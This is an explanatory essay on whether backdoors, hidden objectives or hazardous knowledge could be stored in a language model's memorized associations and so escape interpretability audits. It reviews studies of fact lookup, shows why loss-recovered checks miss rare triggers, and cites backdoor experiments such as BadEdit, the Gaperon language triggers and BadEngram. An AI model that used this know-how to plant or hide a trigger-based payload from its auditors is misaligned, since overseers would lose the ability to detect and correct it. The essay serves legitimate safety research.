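# Whether safety-relevant goals or hazardous knowledge could hide inside a language model's memorized associations

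## How language models store associations and what an audit examines

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To predict well, it needs many facts, such as that LeBron James plays basketball, the Colosseum is in Italy, and the plural of "child" is "children". Training stores these facts as associations in the network's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. A stored association is a memorized link from a specific input pattern (the key) to a specific output or internal vector (the value).

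Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its weights and internal activity, partly to check that the network is safe. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of the computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Memorized facts are hard to specify this way because there are so many of them and most seem to follow no rule. Some researchers therefore propose treating fact lookup as a black box and explaining only the algorithms that use its output.

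The worry is that the sealed component could also hold such things as a backdoor, a hidden objective or hazardous knowledge. A backdoor is behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. For example, a model might write sound code until a certain phrase (the trigger) appears in the request, and then write code with a security hole (the payload). A hidden objective is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour across situations and that the model does not disclose. Hazardous knowledge is technical information that would materially help someone cause serious harm.

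### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes two contributions and adds them to the vector already there:

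h(new) = h(old) + a + m

Here h is the vector at that position, a is the contribution from attention, and m is the contribution from the feed-forward layer, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running sum h as the residual stream. Attention consists of many separate heads and moves information from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a first matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (a common choice sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

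*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presents evidence that facts are stored largely in the MLPs. The researchers tested GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, such as one that places the Space Needle in Seattle. They ran each statement intact, then with noise added to the subject's name, then with the noise but with one internal state restored to its value from the intact run. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. When they restored only the MLP's contribution at that token, the recovery peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

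In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) traced how language models recall facts, mostly using Pythia-2.8b. When a prompt ends with "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", the early MLP layers add what the model associates with Bryant (basketball, the NBA, the Lakers) to the residual stream by the end of his name, before the model processes the words that specify which association is needed. Attention heads at the final token then extract the answer. Some attend to the name and extract one kind of attribute regardless of the question, so a head specialized in sports still raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. Others attend to "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports, largely regardless of the name. The correct answer gets the highest total score because these separate contributions add up on it.

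Recall therefore has a lookup stage and a use stage, and the proposal to seal off the lookup draws its line between the two.

### The MLP layer as a memory

The usual description of the lookup stage comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Their formula, f(x·Kᵀ)·V, is almost that of a key-value memory. Each row of K is a pattern matched against the input x, and the corresponding row of V is what the layer adds when the pattern is present. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 rows of K from a 16-layer model and collected the text fragments that activated each one most strongly. Human annotators found at least one recognizable pattern for every row. One row responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and another to phrases ending in a time range.

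A single row is rarely the whole story, though. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 rows, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual row. Meng and colleagues accordingly use a different description, the linear associative memory, which dates from work by Kohonen and by Anderson in 1972. In it the key k is the whole pattern of activity across the MLP's hidden units, and the second matrix, W, is the memory. The simplest way to store n associations is to add up their outer products:

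W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

The outer product vkᵀ is a grid of numbers in which the entry at row r and column c is the r-th number of v times the c-th number of k. Applying W to the stored key kᵢ gives

Wkᵢ = vᵢ(kᵢ·kᵢ) + the sum, over every other stored pair j, of vⱼ(kⱼ·kᵢ)

If every key has length 1, the first term equals vᵢ, the desired value. If the keys are also orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero, the remaining terms vanish and the memory returns exactly vᵢ.

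An example with two facts in two dimensions shows this. The output directions are (1, 0) for basketball and (0, 1) for baseball. The keys are (0.6, 0.8) for LeBron James and (0.8, −0.6) for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and they are orthogonal. Adding the outer products of each player's output direction and key gives the matrix W with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying W by James's key gives (0.36 + 0.64, 0.48 − 0.48) = (1, 0), the direction for basketball. Multiplying W by Judge's key gives (0, 1), the direction for baseball.

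If Judge's key moves to (1, 0), its dot product with James's key becomes 0.6. The rows of W become (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and James's key returns (1, 0.6). Basketball still scores highest, but baseball now scores 0.6. If we then add a third player, George Brett, with the key (0, 1) and the value baseball, James's key returns (1, 1.4). The memory now gives the wrong sport for James, although his own entry hasn't changed. No other choice of W would fix this, because James's key is a positive mixture of the other two. Any matrix that scores baseball highest for both of those keys also scores it highest for his. Real layers largely avoid this problem because their keys have thousands of dimensions and come out of a nonlinear step.

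Language models tolerate some interference between stored associations, and in a sense they benefit from it, because overlapping keys let them store more. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a d × d matrix can hold roughly d² associations if the keys point in random, slightly overlapping directions and the output only has to match the right answer better than any other. With one-hot keys, which are exactly orthogonal, it holds d. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the gap between the right answer and its nearest rival into a signal from the stored pair itself and cross-talk from all the others. The model can recall a fact as long as the signal exceeds the cross-talk by enough to tolerate the noisy queries that attention delivers.

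A new entry disturbs existing ones more when their keys are similar, and an entry with an unusual enough key can leave the others almost unchanged. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that training a model on new facts about meaningless identifier strings reduced its existing knowledge by at most 4 percentage points, even with a million new facts. New facts whose keys resembled real entities caused much more forgetting.

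The description of MLPs as key-value memories has two weaknesses, and both affect what an audit could isolate. First, a transformer can store facts outside its MLPs. In the constructions of Nichani and colleagues, the attention matrices can hold the facts instead. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a design in which the vector for the subject already carries its attributes and a small MLP only decodes them. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues wanted a small transformer to read facts only from an MLP they had built, and they had to freeze part of the attention layer to keep it from storing facts too. Second, Garcia and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, any MLP can be rewritten exactly as a key-value memory over a set of its own inputs and outputs, even if it computes a general rule. The rewriting alone therefore cannot show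 that a layer has memorized anything.

### Memorizing and generalizing

The two differ in the length of their shortest full description. A program that sorts a list of numbers takes a few lines, however long the list is. A table of arbitrary pairs has no such short description. If there are K keys and each can take any of V values, there are V^K possible tables, and specifying one of them takes at least K × log₂V bits. Garcia and colleagues use this count to set a lower bound on the number of parameters any model needs. For 1,500 athletes and three sports, the minimum is about 2,400 bits, and each additional athlete adds about 1.6. From here on, "lookup table" means a function specified by its individual entries because no shorter rule generates them.

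Google DeepMind's interpretability team made the same distinction after failing to fully reverse-engineer how Pythia-2.8b looks up athletes' sports. In a pure memorization task, known examples don't help predict new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing LeBron James's team doesn't reveal which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. The team separates microfeatures, which pick out one example ("is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share ("first name is George"). In pure memorization, no macrofeature helps predict the answer. A neuron inside the lookup might output 3 for James and 1 for Judge, and the only accurate way to describe it is to list its output for each athlete.

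Most real tasks combine rules with memorization. English plurals follow a short rule, "add s", plus exceptions that speakers have to memorize. Recalling which sport an athlete plays is almost pure memorization, although the name gives some hint. A backdoored model also looks like a mixture, with ordinary behaviour as the rule and the trigger as an exception.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

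Interpretability researchers describe what a network represents in terms of features, properties of the input that the network encodes as directions in its vectors. A circuit is a graph of simple operations that compute some features from others. Listing a model's neurons does not list its features, because features do not each have their own neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed why by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, it represented more than two, using overlapping directions, which caused some interference. They call this arrangement superposition. The arithmetic is the same as for the overlapping keys above.

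Two tools recur in this field. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to read off one chosen property, so they have to name the property first. A sparse autoencoder needs no names. It learns to turn an activation vector a into a much longer code z that is almost all zeros, and to rebuild a from z, by minimizing

‖a − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the decoder. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilding, and the second, with a weight λ, penalizes codes that use many entries. Ideally each entry of z corresponds to one feature.

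In practice the resulting list is incomplete and partly arbitrary. Some information is always lost because of the pressure towards zeros. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training the same autoencoder twice on the same model and data may produce different concepts.

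### Enumerative safety and the algorithm-level audit

In September 2022 Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, argued that listing all of a model's features would be a promising way to show that it will never do certain things, and to catch problems nobody had thought to look for. They added in a footnote that a model that represents the world will also represent deception, so it is more useful to show that deception features play no part in certain circuits than to expect the model to have none. In May 2023 their co-author Chris Olah, in *Interpretability Dreams*, called this direction a "north star" for the group's research, but also "vague" and "highly speculative". Later that year *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* described enumerative safety as an "ambitious dream" in which a complete list of a model's features would guarantee the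 absence of dangerous behaviour. Enthusiasm has since cooled. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, by 2024 and 2025 different teams were mapping the same model and getting different results, though researchers still use both probes and sparse autoencoders for everyday work.

An algorithm-level audit only has to explain how a model computes with its internal representations, and it takes the memorized facts the model looks up as given. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, an auditor would establish which attention heads read the name, which read "plays the sport of", and how their contributions combine into an answer. The auditor would assume that Bryant's key returns a vector containing "basketball". They could check that one entry by prompting the model, but would not check the rest of the lookup table.

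Suppose, then, that W contains these two terms among millions of others:

v(basketball) · k(LeBron James)ᵀ

v(payload) · k(trigger)ᵀ

Both terms are grids of numbers of the same size, and the model stores only their sum, so an auditor can't see either one separately in the weights. Neither term follows from a general rule. Each contributes almost nothing until its key arrives, then adds its value to the residual stream for later layers to use. An auditor who accepts the first term as a fact about basketball would, under the same policy, accept the second without examining it, unless the way the model uses the payload reveals it.

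## The case for leaving fact lookup unexplained

The proposal to leave fact lookup unexplained came from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tried in 2023 to explain, neuron by neuron, how one language model looks up which sport an athlete plays. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) report that they mostly failed, and they recommend that other researchers treat this kind of lookup as a black box.

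The team had picked fact lookup because they expected it to be hard. Most circuits that researchers had explained by then used a few attention heads, and the standard method was to find one important component and work backwards from it. But the team expected each fact to be spread over many neurons in superposition, because every stored fact helps a model predict text, so training favours storing as many as possible.

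### Narrowing the lookup to five layers

The team used Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model they found that could do the task for many athletes. They selected 1,500 athletes from the public database Wikidata who play baseball, basketball or American football and whose sport the model gave a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with an example about the golfer Tiger Woods, which favours none of the three answers, and ended with a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

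Google DeepMind's researchers then removed parts of the model and checked how many athletes' sports it still got right. They found that attention layers 0 and 1 gather the pieces of a name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector that encodes the sport, and attention heads in later layers copy the sport to the end of the prompt. One head in layer 16 did much of the copying. The researchers replaced everything from that layer onwards with a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum per sport and picks the highest. They built the classifier from the head's weights, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

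The same classifier was already right about 90% of the time when applied after layer 6. Deleting the text before the name made little difference, as did disabling attention from layer 2 upwards. With both changes, the classifier was right for 85% of athletes after layer 6 and for up to 94% when more layers were kept.

The isolated part of the model was a plain stack of five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that mapped a name to a sport. The remaining task was to explain how it did this.

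### Two hypotheses about the mechanism

The lookup has to combine names and can't just add up hints from each part. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but that is no reason to think that someone called Michael Duncan does. A single neuron can make the combination:

max(0, is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

The AND of an athlete's first and last names equals 1 when both names are present and 0 otherwise. In the account called single-step detokenization, many neurons each compute this AND for several athletes at once and add every known fact about those athletes directly to the residual stream. Any one neuron makes mistakes, such as responding to the mismatched name "Tim Jordan", but the mistakes cancel out because each athlete has a different set of neurons.

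If that were right, the five layers would work in parallel, without using each other's output. But performance dropped when Google DeepMind's researchers cut the connections between pairs of layers, especially connections that start at layer 2. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a given person. The researchers disabled the neurons one at a time and compared the damage across nine facts that the model could recall about Michael Jordan. The damage hardly correlated between facts, except for one pair whose answers are both years.

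A more elaborate test asked where the model combines the two names. For any quantity f inside the model, they computed

excess = f(Michael Jordan) − f(other first name, Jordan) − f(Michael, other surname) + f(both names different)

with averages over about 100 alternative first names and surnames. The excess is zero if f just adds up the two names, and positive if f responds to the combination. Neurons that write directly to the copying head should produce most of the excess themselves if the lookup takes a single step. The median share was about 23%, so earlier neurons had already done much of the combining. The researchers warn against leaning too hard on this one, since it is a difference of differences with many subjective choices in the set-up, but it agrees with the simpler tests.

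They had more sympathy for a two-stage mechanism, which they called hash and lookup. It starts from a problem with simple detectors. If a detector gives each first name and each surname a score s and adds them, then

s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan)

because both sides contain the same four scores. If both real players score above some threshold, at least one of the invented names must as well. Early layers could avoid this by scrambling each full name into a vector nearly orthogonal to all the others, and later layers could then look up the scrambled version.

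The evidence was mixed. A probe for the sport scored about 50% on the raw name pieces, where chance is 33%, and improved fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Under pure scrambling, the probe should have stayed at chance until the lookup began and then improved abruptly. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not do. However, the MLPs broke the additive pattern in the equation above. On the team's measure, they went 60–70% of the way to making the swapped names unrelated to the originals, compared with 20–40% when the researchers shuffled the weights at random. The team concluded that the strict version of the hypothesis is false and that the looser version ("mostly hashing, with some information about the sport leaking through") is very hard to falsify.

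One neuron, in layer 5, did have a fairly clear role. It is usually more active for baseball players than for others, and disabling it raised the model's average loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links" headings.

The team stopped after six to seven person-months. They suspected that the mechanism might be fundamentally uninterpretable but said they were nowhere near ruling out an explanation. In a later review, Neel Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and said they had helped move his research away from reverse-engineering whole models.

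### The argument for a sealed component

The argument that came out of this failure starts from the premise that an almost purely memorized table has no shorter description to discover. A lookup could still be very easy to read if the network used one neuron per athlete. But each neuron in Pythia-2.8b has 5,120 weights, which is a lot to use for one choice among three sports, and nothing in training rewards a readable layout.

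Research on storage capacity partly supports this step. According to Garcia and colleagues, earlier studies consistently found that trained models store facts at the asymptotically optimal rate, meaning that the number of parameters they need grows only in proportion to the information in the table. A model that stores facts this efficiently has limited room for wasteful but readable designs. However, the result holds only up to a constant factor, so a moderately wasteful, readable design is still possible.

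Google DeepMind's researchers argue that the only complete explanation of a pure lookup is the full table, because no general property of the names predicts the answer. Even if someone found an organizing principle, for example that each neuron provides weak evidence for an answer and the layer combines that evidence, it is unclear what anyone could use it for.

After layer 6, a linear classifier can identify the athlete's sport from the lookup's output, so an algorithm-level audit can start there. Nanda and colleagues compare the lookup to a transformer's table of token vectors, which has about 50,000 entries and which interpretability researchers routinely accept without explanation. They expect most of the computation that matters for safety to happen in the middle and late layers.

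This division of labour is sensible for someone who wants to know how a model reasons with facts. The team recommend it only for recalling attributes of a named entity, and they describe the step from athletes to other kinds of fact as an extrapolation. But two of its premises look weaker if the purpose is to rule out something harmful.

Fact lookup has far more possible inputs to check than the token vectors it is compared with. An auditor can print the token vectors as a table with 50,000 rows, but the lookup layers accept strings of tokens, and 50,000 tokens can form 2.5 billion strings of length two and 125 trillion of length three. Nanda and colleagues mention this difference but set it aside because they consider only the names of known entities, a far smaller set. A backdoor's trigger doesn't have to be a known name. The athlete study also covered only 1,500 facts, in a model that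 the team thought held more than 50,000.

The other premise is that early layers do little besides inject facts. Google DeepMind researchers tested a strong version of this on ordinary text. They removed all but the last few tokens before a given position and measured how much the residual stream there changed. Even after the first layer, the similarity to the full-text version was often between 0.9 and 0.95. Squaring that gives the share of the vector that stayed the same, roughly 80–90%, so the rest depended on earlier text. This dependence was strongest at punctuation marks and common words such as "and" and "of". An auditor who treats these layers as a table of names and leaves them unexamined would also miss some other processing.

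### Measuring the loss that known facts recover

Nanda and colleagues raise the main difficulty in a footnote. They write that without understanding the mechanism, it might be hard to verify that one has found all the facts the MLPs inject. They reply that one can use the known facts to measure the "loss recovered" on a representative dataset.

Loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its unit is the nat. In the usual form of the measure, an auditor would replace the lookup layers with an explicit table of known facts and calculate

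loss recovered = (L_off − L_table) / (L_off − L_original)

L_original is the untouched model's average loss, L_off is its average loss with the lookup disabled, and L_table is its average loss with the table replacing the lookup. A score of 1 means that the model predicts the test text as well with the table as with the original layers.

This is a good check on common facts. If the auditor had missed every baseball player, the score would show it. It is close to useless for rare entries, because an average weights each entry by how often it comes up. Suppose a trigger affects one token in a billion and shifts the loss there by 10 nats, which is a change in probability by a factor of about 22,000. The average loss then moves by

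10 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.00000001 nats

Suppose the lookup as a whole contributes 0.5 nats per token. A table that recovered 99.9% of this would be an extraordinary success, but it would still leave 0.0005 nats per token unexplained, which is 50,000 times the trigger's contribution. The auditor would have no reason to suspect that the remainder contained anything but harmless facts, such as those about obscure athletes.

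In practice, the test text probably wouldn't contain the trigger. A sample of 10 million tokens has about a 99% chance of missing it, and then the measured shift is exactly zero. The auditor would need about 3 billion tokens for a 95% chance of including it. Someone who plants a backdoor can also choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text, in which case a larger sample doesn't help.

Omitting the backdoor can even raise the score slightly. If the trigger appears by chance in ordinary text, the payload is a bad prediction of what comes next, so a table without the trigger will predict better than the original model.

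Measuring the largest difference on any single token, instead of the average, would fix part of this. A 10-nat gap would no longer be diluted, but a table of known facts will also be badly wrong about rare harmless facts, which can produce similar gaps. If that happens on one token in a million, 3 billion tokens will produce 3,000 false alarms. The method also still works only if the trigger appears somewhere in the text.

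### Recognizing the circuits that use the facts

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, suggested a different way out in a comment on the original article. He shared the team's pessimism and added the example of canary strings, which are random strings that people put into documents to check later whether a model has trained on those documents. Models can often reproduce some of these strings, even though a random string has no general features. Chan was unsure how a sparse autoencoder would handle such one-off cases. A canary string is harmless, but it resembles a trigger because it is arbitrary and rare, and the model has stored it anyway.

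Chan hoped that no "interesting" cognition depends largely on uninterpretable memorization. We might never list all the facts that a dangerous capability draws on, but we could "at least recognize the circuits building on factual representations" and make use of that.

The case for leaving fact lookup unexplained assumes that the danger is in how a model uses facts. That seems right for some dangers. A model that deceives its users across many topics has to keep track of what they believe and choose its answers accordingly, and the machinery for doing so would presumably be active often enough to find. The assumption is much weaker when the harmful behavior needs no machinery of its own. A model that writes insecure code after a certain phrase can use its usual code-writing circuits, with a stored value steering them towards a different result. An auditor could understand those circuits perfectly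 and still not know that the phrase makes them produce insecure code.

The idea also depends on auditors being able to find harmful circuits. Researchers find circuits by running prompts and seeing which components matter, as the DeepMind team did with its 1,500 names. If a harmful circuit acts only when a trigger is present, the auditor needs the trigger, or another way to activate the circuit, to see it work. Chan said the idea "might be possible", and it is a reasonable guide to where interpretability work will be useful. Using it as a safety guarantee would require a separate argument that a stored entry can't do serious harm through ordinary circuits.

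### Later attempts to locate and read the table

Since 2023 other researchers have gone back to the sealed component, and their results complicate the picture in both directions.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the layers a name has to pass through. In prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let Merkel's representation go through only a few chosen layers and, in the skipped layers, substituted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. In one worked example, the search jumped to layer 4 and then to layer 8.

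For most facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the answer was fully available by the early-to-middle layers, which fits the DeepMind team's account, in which the model looks up a fact and then uses it. But most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one alternative route, usually longer and deeper. Lookup is therefore less cleanly separated from the rest of the model than the sealing proposal suggests. Because of the alternative routes, deleting a harmful entry along one route may also leave another intact.

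Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found more order inside the lookup than the 2023 result would lead one to expect. They searched seven models for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. For each entity they wrote varied prompts ("The origin of Donald Trump", "The role of Donald Trump") and ranked every neuron by

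S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where z is the neuron's activation at the end of the name, relative to its normal level. A high score means that the neuron responds strongly and does so whatever the prompt is about.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of 200 well-known entities. When the researchers reversed the sign of Barack Obama's neuron and amplified it, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. In the reverse test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector for an entity, and switched on the named entity's neuron. On questions the model could answer when it saw the name, a correct answer appeared among its top five predictions 63.3% of the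 time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron. They tuned the strength separately for each entity, so 63.3% is probably somewhat high.

The neuron for Obama also responded to most misspellings of his name, and the neuron for Paris responded to the city's name in other languages. So parts of the lookup have readable keys, at least for famous entities in this model. The keys are not perfectly separate (Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron), and the effects were weaker in the other model families. Yona and colleagues think the neurons act as access points to facts stored across many other components, so finding a neuron does not reveal which facts it gives access to.

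The bigger limitation for an audit is that the search starts with a name. The researchers could find the neuron for Obama because they knew to write prompts about Obama. Finding the neuron for a trigger the same way would require prompts that contain the trigger.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, 2025) describes a way to separate memorized material in the weights without specifying what was memorized. The method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized example, some directions are very sharp because a small change ruins the recall. These directions differ between examples, so each looks almost flat in an average over many inputs, while directions that many inputs share stay curved.

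To estimate the average curvature for a weight matrix W, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and computed

A = average of a·aᵀ and G = average of g·gᵀ

where a is the vector entering W and g is the gradient of the loss at its output. If v is one of A's principal directions (eigenvectors), with size μ, and u is one of G's, with size λ, the weight component uvᵀ has an estimated curvature of λμ. It is an outer product, just as a single stored association is, although one component needn't correspond to one fact. The researchers ranked the components and deleted the flattest ones from three late MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B.

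Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word. Afterwards it could recite 3.4%, and for a separate set of historical quotations the figure was 16.1%. Its other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
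| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edited model lost more accuracy on rarer kinds of fact. Its accuracy on which person runs which company fell by 78%, while its accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. This is good evidence that memorization and reasoning depend on partly different weights, and it is the best support so far for treating the table as a distinct component. The division is not clean, though, because arithmetic follows rules and yet fared worse than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model set up every step correctly and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully erased anything, and they expect that memorized text could resurface after further training.

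Neither team tested harmful entries. Yona and colleagues tested popular people, places and other well-known entities, and Merullo and colleagues tested memorized passages, quotations and standard benchmarks. A backdoor would plausibly sit among the flat components, since almost no input uses it, and deleting them would plausibly weaken it. But a trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens would most likely be absent from the 20 million used to estimate the curvature, so the backdoor's component would be hard to tell from one the model doesn't use. The backdoor would also share the flat part of the weights with facts about company bosses, famous quotations and some of the model's arithmetic.

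## Backdoors as stored associations

A backdoor fits the key-value picture of an MLP, with the trigger as the key and the payload as the value. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) draw this comparison in *BadEdit*, and the resemblance is close enough that researchers have used fact-editing methods to plant backdoors.

Unlike a stored fact, which the model only has to recall when the text calls for it, a backdoor has to fire whenever its trigger appears, whatever the surrounding text says. Li and colleagues point out that one key is therefore not enough, because the model's internal pattern at the trigger varies a great deal with the context.

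A small calculation shows why. Suppose the key at the trigger is a mixture of a part t that the trigger always contributes and a part c that comes from the surrounding text:

k = 0.8t + 0.6c

Here t and c have length 1 and are orthogonal, so k also has length 1. If the model stores the payload under the key from one text and then meets the trigger in an unrelated text, the dot product of the two keys is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the memory returns the payload at 64% of full strength. If the trigger's share of the key were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the payload would return at 9%, and cross-talk from other associations would probably drown it out.

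A backdoor that works in every context therefore needs either many keys for one payload or earlier layers that turn the trigger into nearly the same vector each time. The second option involves a small computation, so an auditor has slightly more to find than with an ordinary fact.

### Where the association sits

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt to locate a backdoor by disabling parts of a model. They trained toy models with three layers and 338,000 parameters on strings of positive and negative words. Positive words normally followed positive words, but after the trigger word the models switched to negative ones. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger, then counted how many of the ten most likely next words were negative.

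In the simpler version of the task, the share of negative words was 35% before any change. It fell to zero when the researchers replaced any one of the three MLPs. Replacing the attention in layer 1 also reduced it to zero but made the output incoherent. Replacing the attention in layer 2 raised the share to 44%, and doing so in layer 3 lowered it to 8%. When the researchers froze the MLPs during training, the models could still learn a weak backdoor, but learning it took 50% longer and it produced 60% less negativity. So the backdoor formed most easily in the MLPs, but it could form elsewhere.

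This agrees with the evidence that facts are stored largely in MLPs. However, a one-word trigger in a vocabulary of a few hundred words is about the easiest case for a lookup. Later work used Gaperon, a family of French-English models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining for research. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

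Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether these triggers have attention heads of their own or use the ones that normally set the output language. They ran English text followed by a fake Latin phrase, and replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. Then they measured how much likelier a French or German continuation became. They also ran a version without triggers, comparing contexts in the target language with English ones. For each version they listed the ten heads with the largest effect, and they measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

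J = (number of heads on both lists) / (number of heads on either list)

In the 8-billion-parameter model, J was 0.33 for French, where five of the ten heads were the same, and 0.43 for German, where six were the same. Across three model sizes, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. By chance, it would be less than 0.01.

These backdoors therefore run partly on ordinary circuits, much as assumed in the earlier example of insecure code. But this payload is well suited to reusing existing circuits, because every bilingual model already has machinery for choosing a language. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

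Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model layer by layer. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the phrase's nine tokens into the last position, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the total effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers without any MLP adding to it. In some of these layers, language probes still classify the text as English. The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

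They also shuffled the trigger's three words. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 70% of the time. But scrambling the tokens across word boundaries broke the trigger. The model seems to assemble each word exactly and then check that all three are present, without depending much on their order.

Published studies disagree about where backdoors are located in a model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) mentions two other studies, one of which found the signs of a backdoor concentrated in deeper layers, while the other could suppress a backdoor by disabling about 3% of the attention heads. Some of the disagreement probably arises because recognizing a trigger and producing a payload are different processes. Both Gaperon studies place recognition within roughly the first quarter of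 the layers. This is a problem for the proposal to seal off fact lookup, because the layers it would leave unexplained in Pythia-2.8b, layers 2 to 6, are in the same part of the network.

### Models with an explicit memory table

Nobody can identify the lookup table in an ordinary transformer, but some recent models have an explicit one. The Chinese company DeepSeek proposed a design of this kind called Engram. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model released in August 2026, has a similar component called Per-Layer Embedding, with a table of about 51 billion parameters.

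At each position, Engram takes the last few tokens and applies a fixed hash function, which turns them into row numbers. It fetches those rows from the table and combines them into a vector e. The same tokens always fetch the same rows. A gate then decides how much of the result to let through:

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_k e) / √d )

Here h is the current vector in the residual stream, d is the number of entries in h, W_k is a learned matrix, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The component adds α·W_o·e and a term that mixes in neighbouring positions to the residual stream. W_o is a second learned matrix.

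Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, used this design to test whether a backdoor can consist of table lookup. Their model was small, with 14.2 million parameters, and chose between five options. They trained a backdoor into the memory component alone, changing only the 72 rows that the trigger's tokens address and the weights that read the table. The model showed the payload on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger (the attack success rate) and on 0.1% of matched inputs without it.

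They then undid one part of the mechanism at a time. The trigger stayed in the input, where the rest of the model could still process it.

| Change to the backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 96.60% |
| Fetch the rows that the trigger-free input would fetch | 0.13% |
| Restore the clean retrieved values | 0.15% |
| Close the gate at the trigger | 0.32% |
| Restore the clean gate only | 95.07% |
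| Restore the clean output of W_o only | 8.90% |

When Fogel and colleagues copied the memory component's altered outputs into the clean model, the attack success rate was again 96.6%. The lookup was therefore necessary and sufficient for this backdoor. This is the clearest causal evidence so far that a backdoor can be a stored association in a fairly literal sense. It doesn't show that a backdoor would form there on its own, because they let training change only the memory component.

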